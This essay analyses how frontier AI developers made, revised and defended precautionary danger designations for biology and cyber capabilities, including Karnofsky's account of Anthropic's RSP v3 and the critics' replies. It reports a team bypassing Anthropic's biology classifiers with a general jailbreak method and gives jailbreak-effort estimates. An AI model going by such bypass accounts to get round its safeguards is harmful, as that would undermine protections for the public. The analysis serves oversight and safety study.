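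| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High as a precaution | Safeguards against biological misuse |
| October 2026 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon | Cyberattack and biology | Could not rule out "approaching" the critical levels | Classifiers, monitoring, early access for trusted defenders |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Cyberattack | Critical | Access for vetted customers only |

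Meta isn't in the table because its published safety policy doesn't show how it classified any particular model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists policies from 12 developers, including Meta and xAI but no Chinese company. A developer without a published policy has no public threshold to measure its models against, so its silence about a model's danger doesn't show that it tested the model and found it safe.

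### The eight weeks between Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI started preparing before Anthropic's announcement, so it was not only copying Anthropic. Its framework, dated April 15, 2025, five weeks before the announcement, said that its models could not yet pose severe biological risks, even without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. OpenAI had already defined the High threshold for biology, and it put early versions of the safeguards on o3 that month. Its public warning that upcoming models would reach High came in June, after Anthropic had acted, so it is weaker evidence that OpenAI decided independently.

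Anthropic influenced how OpenAI makes danger designations. OpenAI acknowledged in footnotes to its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled those in Anthropic's policy, and that its criteria for choosing which dangers to track drew partly on Meta's framework. The companies were therefore borrowing each other's procedures before any of them had made a designation.

The best evidence that OpenAI matched Anthropic's designation is that it classed o3 as below High before the designation and treated ChatGPT agent as High after it, although the two models scored similarly on most biology tests. The agent's gains on some tasks may fully explain the change, but when the evidence is this close to the threshold, a rival's example could easily affect the decision. OpenAI had begun preparing safeguards before Anthropic's designation, so the designation didn't prompt that work,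 but it could still have influenced the decision to treat the agent as High.

Similar progress at the two companies could also produce a gap of eight weeks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found rapid improvement in every field tested, with performance in some areas doubling every eight months. At that rate, a developer about 15% behind its rival would reach the rival's current level in eight weeks. Models' ability to help with biological weapons may not improve at the same rate, but companies this close could cross similar thresholds within weeks of each other, even if neither influenced the other.

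Google DeepMind's comparison of general abilities in its Deep Think card supports this explanation.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI o3 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 21.6% | 20.3% | 25.4% | 34.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.0% | 88.9% | 91.7% | 99.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 74.2% | 72.0% | 79.0% | 87.6% |

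Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored almost the same, and neither developer treated its model as if it had crossed a biological threshold. Deep Think scored much higher, and Google DeepMind did take such precautions for it. Deep Think also beat the company's previous best model on every multiple-choice test of CBRN knowledge that the company reported. This pattern is consistent with companies becoming worried when their own models passed roughly the same level of ability. However, Google DeepMind chose the tests in the table, and none of them measures how much a model could help someone with weapons.

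Google DeepMind announced its precautions 15 days after OpenAI did. In that time it could hardly have carried out expert red-teaming, modelled the likely attacks with outside specialists and built a monitoring system. It had ten weeks after Anthropic's announcement, which might have been enough for some of this work. But it was already testing its models regularly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Similar progress at the three companies therefore explains the first biological designations better than a decision to match rivals does, although rivals may have affected the timing or wording.

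### A threshold that changed before a release

Google DeepMind's reversal on Deep Think is the clearest case of a developer withdrawing a precautionary designation. In November 2025, the company said that it initially could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, but that later analysis confirmed it had not. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold. This is evidence against the idea that designations work as a ratchet, although the company kept the safeguards.

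But Google DeepMind had rewritten the threshold in between. On September 22, two months before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, it published version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Under the old definition, a model reached the critical level if it significantly helped an attacker with few resources to follow scientific protocols, and so substantially increased the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. Under the new one, a model reaches that level if the help it gives attackers with low to medium resources is enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios.

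The new definition includes better-resourced attackers, so it could cover models that the old one missed and isn't simply more lenient. But expected harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%. That threefold increase might meet the old definition. The model would add 0.02 expected successful attacks per decade if one group tries each decade, and 0.2 if ten groups do. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its estimates of harm were highly uncertain.

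Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old alert threshold. It did better than Deep Think, the model that had set off the alert, on questions about DNA cloning and about as well on virology troubleshooting. Google DeepMind based its finding partly on expert red-teaming, where Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved people time and didn't give them enough detail to act on.

The company also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices, run by Panoplia Laboratories and co-funded by the Frontier Model Forum. This was apparently the trial that Hong and colleagues reported in 2026. The final results of that trial were too uncertain to show that the model was safe.

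Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro still reached the cyber alert threshold, which suggests that the company did not rewrite its thresholds just to clear the new model. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard problems in a test of cyber skills, while Deep Think had solved 4 of 12 in what appears to be the same set. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 newer challenges from start to finish, and the company concluded that it was below the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes the same conclusion about the next version, which had stronger cyber skills.

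Google DeepMind also saved little on safeguards, since it kept the ones for biology. It may have benefited in other ways, because a company that says its model is below a threshold faces fewer questions from governments and journalists than one that says it doesn't know. The evidence doesn't show that this was the motive, but Google DeepMind could have avoided the suspicion by testing Gemini 3 Pro against both definitions and publishing both results.

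Google DeepMind's next revision of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was stricter in some respects. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the changes, the company added "tracked capability levels", which require it to assess and reduce significant risks before a model reaches a critical level. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insider threats and well-resourced non-state groups.

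The doubts about biology returned in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google DeepMind's finding that it could not rule out the model "approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons without safeguards. In 2025, the company had a category called "cannot rule out being at" the critical level. Almost any improving model could be approaching a threshold, so the new wording makes it harder to tell whether Argon received the formal designation. The company added safeguards in response.

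Google DeepMind was more definite about automated research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

### Comparable scores without a designation

Grok 4 is the best candidate for a model whose developer avoided a danger designation. It scored higher than o3 on all three general tests in Google DeepMind's comparison, and xAI named expert-level biology as the area of highest concern. OpenAI had given ChatGPT agent a precautionary danger designation even though the model fell short of experts on one of its biology tests.

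xAI justified its judgment by pointing to strong existing controls on the spread of weapons. Google DeepMind made a similar point about Deep Think, noting that an attacker would need restricted materials and specialised skills, but it still took precautions. The two companies therefore drew different conclusions from similar facts. A developer that counts on outside barriers can accept a very capable model as low risk, while one that asks only what the model can do may not.

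This doesn't show that xAI was trying to avoid the burden of safeguards. A model that beats experts on biology questions can't necessarily help a novice in a laboratory. xAI also published the result that now exposes it to criticism, which a company mainly concerned with avoiding scrutiny might have left out. Still, xAI didn't take the same precautionary approach as its rivals, so three designations in ten weeks didn't put enough pressure on every leading developer to follow.

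A company that wants to release a model's weights has a stronger reason to avoid a danger designation. But OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in tests before releasing it, which is hard to reconcile with simply trying to avoid a designation.

### Clauses for when a rival is less careful

All three developers that took precautions in 2025 had at some point made part of their safety policy depend on what competitors did. Anthropic's earlier footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards in some circumstances. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its clause in April, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it at the time.

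OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. Before relaxing its own safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It can then relax them only in that field, and it must share information showing that they remain stronger than the other developer's.

The change also must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, which is easier to achieve the worse the rival behaves. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would block 100 attackers. If nobody else offers a comparable model, relaxing the safeguards could enable all 100. If a rival offers one without safeguards, perhaps 90 would use that instead, and relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would enable only 10 more. OpenAI must keep its safeguards above the rival's level, but that minimum then depends on the least careful developer with a comparable model.

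Even without this clause, a rival can affect OpenAI's decisions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce that a rival's release influenced this judgment, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether competition had weakened a particular set of safeguards.

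These provisions show that developers thought a less careful rival might undercut them, as in the two-developer game, but they don't show that any rival has. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking its precautionary designation in August 2025, when Grok 4 was already available, and does not appear to have announced any relaxation under the clause since. It would have struggled to confirm that Grok 4 was High, since it couldn't confirm this for its own models.

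### How far developers copied each other's policies

If developers readily copied each other's safety practices, their written policies should have become similar. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, tested this indirectly in December 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it scored 12 companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It published each score with quotations and its reasons.

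Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |
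| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could have tripled its score by copying its competitors. The gap was largest in governance, where companies can follow established practice in other industries without waiting for new research. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median was 0%. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audits. Rivals may be more willing to match a danger designation than an audit department, because journalists and customers are more likely to notice the designation.

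SaferAI scored only whether a company had written down a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. Some scores depended on the assessors' judgment. A developer could therefore score badly and still protect its models well. The comparison shows how little the companies had converged by the end of 2025, but not where they stand now, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their policies.

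SaferAI also found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that several of them measured risk relative to competitors. It warned that this could gradually lower standards across the industry. If one company relaxes its safeguards, the next can treat the higher risk as normal and relax its own.

### Mythos and the value of a warning

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, was too powerful to release widely yet. It offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders repair their software first. The decision to restrict access didn't necessarily mean that Mythos had crossed a formal threshold.

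Mint pointed out that Anthropic had built Mythos and run the tests itself, and would benefit if people thought the model was far better than its rivals. Anthropic planned to cover the first $100 million of Glasswing's usage costs and then charge participants five times the price of its previous leading model, Opus. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was research director at OpenAI in 2019, when the company declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release. OpenAI released GPT-2 later that year without a disaster.

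The defensive argument depends on how serious the flaws are. Anthropic said Mythos had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Software makers can check such claims by examining the flaws, which is much easier than verifying a claim about biological weapons. A head start is temporary, because other developers will probably build models with similar skills. Mint noted that some open-source developers pay less attention to safety.

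Apple, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and Google joined Glasswing. Google's participation is especially good evidence that the danger was real, since Google had little reason to promote a product from Anthropic, its rival. But joining required little of these companies, and a company might accept free help with its security even if it thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger.

Anthropic's revenue can't show whether the warning worked as an advertisement. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion, but the company announced the higher figure the day before it announced Mythos. Mythos's higher price could reflect running costs as well as demand for a scarce product. The warning probably did advertise the model's ability, because Anthropic couldn't explain the restriction without saying what Mythos could do. The warning could still have been sincere,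 and Anthropic gave up ordinary sales of the model while the restriction lasted.

OpenAI began treating models as High in cybersecurity two months before the Mythos announcement, so it wasn't following Anthropic in using that label. It later restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. In November 2026, it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

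OpenAI also advertised what the restricted model could do. It said GPT-6 Cyber had helped its researchers find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI had sent 304 critical Linux findings, with proposed fixes, to the software's maintainers.

Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reported that Google gave trusted defenders and its own teams a version without cyber guardrails, and promoted the model's "frontier-level" defensive abilities. Google planned to offer the model to paying customers soon after. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* gives the launch price as $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $10 per million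 output tokens, and doesn't mention a surcharge for defenders. Google therefore doesn't seem to have used the restriction to charge more.

Matching is a more plausible explanation here than for the first biological designations, because Google had taken part in Glasswing before it restricted its own model. But the companies also faced a similar danger, since OpenAI had seen Astra break into a widely used browser. A model that can repair software can often attack it too, and giving it to defenders first is an obvious response, so all three companies may have chosen it for that reason.

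Government pressure may also have contributed. Google said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models, and The Indian Express suggested that the company wanted to avoid a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. The newspaper linked that dispute to the release of Mythos, but Mint reported that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after a disagreement over military use of its models, so Mythos can't have been the original cause.

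Public scores don't show which other developers should have restricted their models. Hindustan Times reported that xAI's Grok 4.7 tied with Argon and Astra at 68% on CWE-bench, which tests how well models repair security flaws. But Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58%, so the test may not track offensive skill closely. Outsiders could show that a rival had avoided a designation only if they had results from the same attack tests that led OpenAI to call Astra Critical.

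## What people who ran these policies say, and their critics

Outsiders can't see the discussions behind a designation, so insiders' accounts are valuable even when the insider has a stake in the outcome. The most detailed is Holden Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives his own views, not Anthropic's. In 2023, he worked with METR to develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted one, joined full-time in January 2025 and started pushing for a rewrite the next month. He then led the rewrite, which became version 3, so he has a stake in both the system he is reviewing and its replacement.

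### How the policy produced safeguards

Karnofsky believes that without something like Anthropic's policy, people would find it easier to jailbreak the company's models for help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. But he thinks much of the achievement was organisational. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that run the models and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with complaints about false alarms, decided which customers to exempt, and worked with the companies that offer Claude on their own platforms to apply the same protections. These people had different managers and priorities and disagreed about what was dangerous. A public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate.

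This helps explain how the classifier research could start before Anthropic decided to designate a model. Researchers already knew from the policy what a future model would need. The designation then presumably set a deadline for the rest of the company.

Karnofsky isn't sure the result justified the effort. The researchers might have done something more useful with their time, and strong protection on a few topics may be worth less than moderate protection on many.

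The designation also led to the public report on Anthropic's safeguards. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that collecting the evidence in one place made the weakest points easier to see. Since then, when colleagues have proposed exempting a customer or changing the classifiers, people have often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update. This discourages the company from weakening its safeguards without forbidding it. Karnofsky says he has seen this in many decisions, but he doesn't give an example of a change that Anthropic abandoned as a result.

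In a comment on the post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that the jailbreak protection was good enough to count as a success. He estimated that people could jailbreak any model with roughly ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay anyone serious about building a biological weapon. Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which the classifiers didn't cover at the time. A member of the team behind that example agreed, but said the team had later bypassed the biology classifiers too, using a general method that took about 40 hours of work to find. He said the team had reported the weakness, which has since been fixed.

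Forty hours is close to the average of 50 that successful attackers needed in Anthropic's public challenge. Having to work that long would stop most casual users, but a patient team could succeed unless Anthropic's monitoring caught its failed attempts first.

### Mixed results on security

The policy also led Anthropic to expand its security work and concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting outgoing data. Karnofsky thinks the expansion was good and the data limits were a reasonable bet. But he worries that Anthropic neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats. He partly blames himself for this, because he had emphasised the theft of weights.

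Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover theft by such employees, in which case he believes Anthropic would probably have met the standard without the data limits.

In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered. It reasoned that the danger from biological weapons depended on many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is sensible, but a company that narrows a standard just before it has to meet it will find it hard to convince outsiders that the argument came before the decision.

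### Pressure to find that a model hasn't crossed

The next thresholds were much more demanding, and staff generally understood them to require protection against hackers working for governments. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

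Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky expected little public benefit from it. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. In a later reply, he explained that he meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

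This is direct evidence for the cost model's prediction that a developer will be reluctant to designate a model if doing so would require a pause. It also helps explain why Anthropic could be so cautious with Claude Opus 4, since that designation required safeguards the company was able to put in place.

Karnofsky's assurance that the calls were reasonable is weaker evidence, because people under pressure often don't notice how the pressure affects them. METR's review gives him some support on automated research, since METR criticized the staff survey but still agreed that the risk was very low. The review didn't cover biological weapons.

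### Ambitious but achievable goals

Karnofsky concludes that a public goal motivates a company best when it is ambitious but achievable, as the goal of resisting jailbreaks was. ASL-3 security was either not very ambitious or unrealistic, depending on how people interpreted it. The goals for the next thresholds were nowhere near achievable, and he saw the urgency disappear. Staff could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. He compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying to beat a personal record than when trying to beat the world record.

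The rule is plausible, but Karnofsky based it on a few goals at one company after seeing how they turned out. An achievable goal can still leave the danger high. Anthropic originally chose its safeguards by asking what would make the risk low, and Karnofsky accepts that the new approach gives this up. He doesn't believe voluntary policies can make the risk very low on their own. He also warns that an achievable goal can do harm if it diverts effort from something more useful, as may have happened with security.

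For precautionary designations, the rule suggests that the label will do most good when the safeguards it requires are difficult but within reach.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky's case against a unilateral pause depends on what he calls the grey zone (Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"), where a developer can neither show that the risk is low nor convince most other people that it is high. He thinks early supporters of these policies, including himself, were wrong to imagine a single line that a company would cross while there was still time to persuade governments to act.

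If a company paused in the grey zone, Karnofsky expects that most people would think it was raising a false alarm. Its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks a company has more influence when it argues for a general slowdown while in the lead, because nobody can say it only wants one because it is losing.

He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because he believes some developers close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than follow its example. He still thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances. He has written a private document about them, but doesn't think he can define them well enough for Anthropic to commit to a pause in advance.

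Most of this is prediction, since no leading developer has tried a long unilateral pause. The argument is stronger in some fields than in others. OpenAI settled its doubts about Astra's cyber capability in 25 days. A developer that can get convincing evidence that quickly could pause for a few weeks without falling years behind. In biology, a pause might end with the evidence still ambiguous, since even the laboratory trial did not resolve Anthropic's doubts.

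### What version 3 changed

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
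| Significantly help expert-backed teams to make novel weapons | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses and advise governments on specific threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
| Sabotage a company that relies on it heavily | Report on the model's abilities, its behaviour and the company's monitoring | Make a strong argument that the model won't carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely |
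| Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Pursue exploratory security projects, monitor all critical AI development and test the model's behaviour | Make a strong argument that neither states, company insiders nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

GovAI points out that Anthropic's new policy reverses the starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now promises less and will do more if competitors do too or if it has a clear lead.

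The policy still includes a conditional commitment to delay. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know whether these conditions apply. Karnofsky says this part of the policy is mainly a signal of the company's intentions.

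Anthropic also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals, and publicly grade its progress towards them. One goal is for its staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to lower them just because it has failed to meet them.

In its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic must assess the overall danger and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. If the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already create similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also either keep the protections it describes in the reports or disclose noteworthy changes, which extends the practice Karnofsky valued in the safeguards report.

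Outside review is required only if a report both covers a model that can dramatically accelerate research and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Karnofsky concedes that the requirement should ideally start earlier. He says Anthropic has little experience with such reviews, and that suitable reviewers are hard to find because many safety organisations have social ties to its staff or might receive donations from them.

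Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the same structure and still doesn't commit the company to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one public example in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When a critic said the first version of the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called that reading "exceedingly lazy" and quoted a passage in which Anthropic committed to pause whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up with its models.

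Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people this impression. But he argues that the policy always allowed revisions and included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. He expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. He suspects there is some truth in the complaints, but says he has seen few specific accounts of who made promises and who relied on them.

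The history of the exception for competitors supports the critics more than Karnofsky's account does. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. People who read the policy in 2023 therefore had good reason to think ordinary competition wouldn't be enough to loosen them. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version.

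Hubinger replied that he had been describing what the policy said at the time and hadn't claimed that it would never change. Thomas was more critical of his colleagues and himself. He wrote that Anthropic's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and he called this poor judgment. His admission is especially credible because he supports version 3 and still works for the company.

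Habryka and Mowshowitz both think Anthropic was right to admit it wouldn't follow the old policy, but they want it to face consequences for having made promises it couldn't keep. Mowshowitz thinks it should now say it "intends" to do things instead of saying it is "committed" to them. GovAI also prefers an honest policy to one that a company won't follow, and notes that Anthropic hasn't lowered any existing protections.

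### Whether fewer consequences lead to more honesty

Karnofsky expects it to be easier to write honestly about danger when the conclusion doesn't trigger a pause. A commenter called aysja argued that if Anthropic felt pressure to understate its models' abilities, as he had described, people should doubt that it can govern itself. She added that the new policy lets it release dangerous models openly. Karnofsky replied that feeling unhealthy pressure doesn't mean a company's governance has failed, and that a more flexible policy isn't necessarily more reckless.

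The two sides are partly talking about different effects. Removing the pause gives Anthropic less reason to hide a bad result, but makes the result less likely to change what the company does. Whether that is an improvement depends on what governments, customers and staff do with the information. GovAI expects a report that admits a high risk while defending a release to attract less attention than a pause would.

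Anthropic's judgment of Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to check whether the company has become more candid. In June 2026, Anthropic found that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That finding sounds close to the February threshold, which covered significant help to expert-backed teams, but only with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. By July, the threshold covered models that could replace the rare specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, for weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19.

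The new definition is more specific, and crossing the threshold no longer requires a pause, so Anthropic had less reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed it. But outsiders can't easily judge how candid Anthropic is if the definition changes from one model to the next.

Chris Painter of METR warned, in a *Time* report quoted by Mowshowitz, that without a threshold that can halt development, danger could increase gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Precautionary designations can provide such a moment, even when the company is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky doubts that the alarm would work if most people didn't find the evidence convincing.

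### The signal to competitors

Critics also worried that Anthropic was inviting a race to the bottom by becoming the first company to give up its implied promise to pause. Karnofsky answered that no leading developer would pause significantly on its own because of such a policy. He thought dropping the promise at the last moment would have sent a worse signal, by showing competitors that a company can abandon its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient.

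One commenter compared the old policy to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating may be pointless once the other side has attacked, but a believable threat to retaliate can prevent the attack. Similarly, a credible promise to pause might have discouraged the race. This would work only if competitors cared whether Anthropic paused. If Karnofsky is right that some of them would welcome a pause, even a credible promise wouldn't deter them.

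GovAI shares the concern about competitors because many of them modelled their policies on Anthropic's and could use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its reports and roadmap. Karnofsky hopes they will copy the good practices instead. He used to expect companies to compete over the text of their policies. He now expects committed employees at some companies to do good work, which other companies will feel pressure to match where it is visible. Anthropic says other developers have built biological-weapons classifiers similar to its own, which gives his view some support.

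I.M.J. McInnis objected that Anthropic treats political will as something it can't influence. He wanted Dario Amodei to say publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky does write that society can't leave safety to the companies, but he puts this in the middle of a long post. GovAI makes a milder complaint, that if Anthropic thinks only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

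Habryka goes further and argues that the whole approach of making safeguards conditional on test results has failed. He thinks it absorbed much of the field's talent and money, which should have gone towards slowing AI development directly. Karnofsky replied that direct attempts to slow AI have had even less success, while testing models and adding safeguards to match has changed what companies do.

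### Karnofsky's personal interest

A commenter was astonished that people had debated the post at such length without mentioning money. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and the commenter pointed out that he stands to become very rich through her if the company sells shares to the public. Karnofsky doesn't appear to have replied.

This interest gives readers a reason to discount his claims that a pause would be futile and that Anthropic's calls were reasonable. It matters less for his claims about how the classifiers reached users, because many colleagues could contradict them. His description of the pressure and his remark about the missing evidence on biology embarrass the company, but they also support the rewrite he wanted.

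Habryka, a strong critic of Anthropic, complained that the company's staff had repeatedly misled him, but he made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he had found clear and consistent over the years. Another commenter disputed this, citing Karnofsky's earlier writing in favour of conditional commitments. Karnofsky pointed out that the same writing had discussed exceptions for when competitors race ahead.

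### Accounts from other developers

Nobody at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI appears to have published an account comparable to Karnofsky's, so it isn't clear whether staff there felt the same internal pressure over where to set a label. Boaz Barak and Johannes Heidecke explained OpenAI's precautions in biology, but neither described such pressure.

One commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* mentioned that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had publicly criticised the tests Anthropic used to rule out automated AI research. The commenter saw this as a sign that competitors can push each other towards better practice. Brown works for a rival and may have wanted to find fault, but METR and Mowshowitz also found weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence for that decision.
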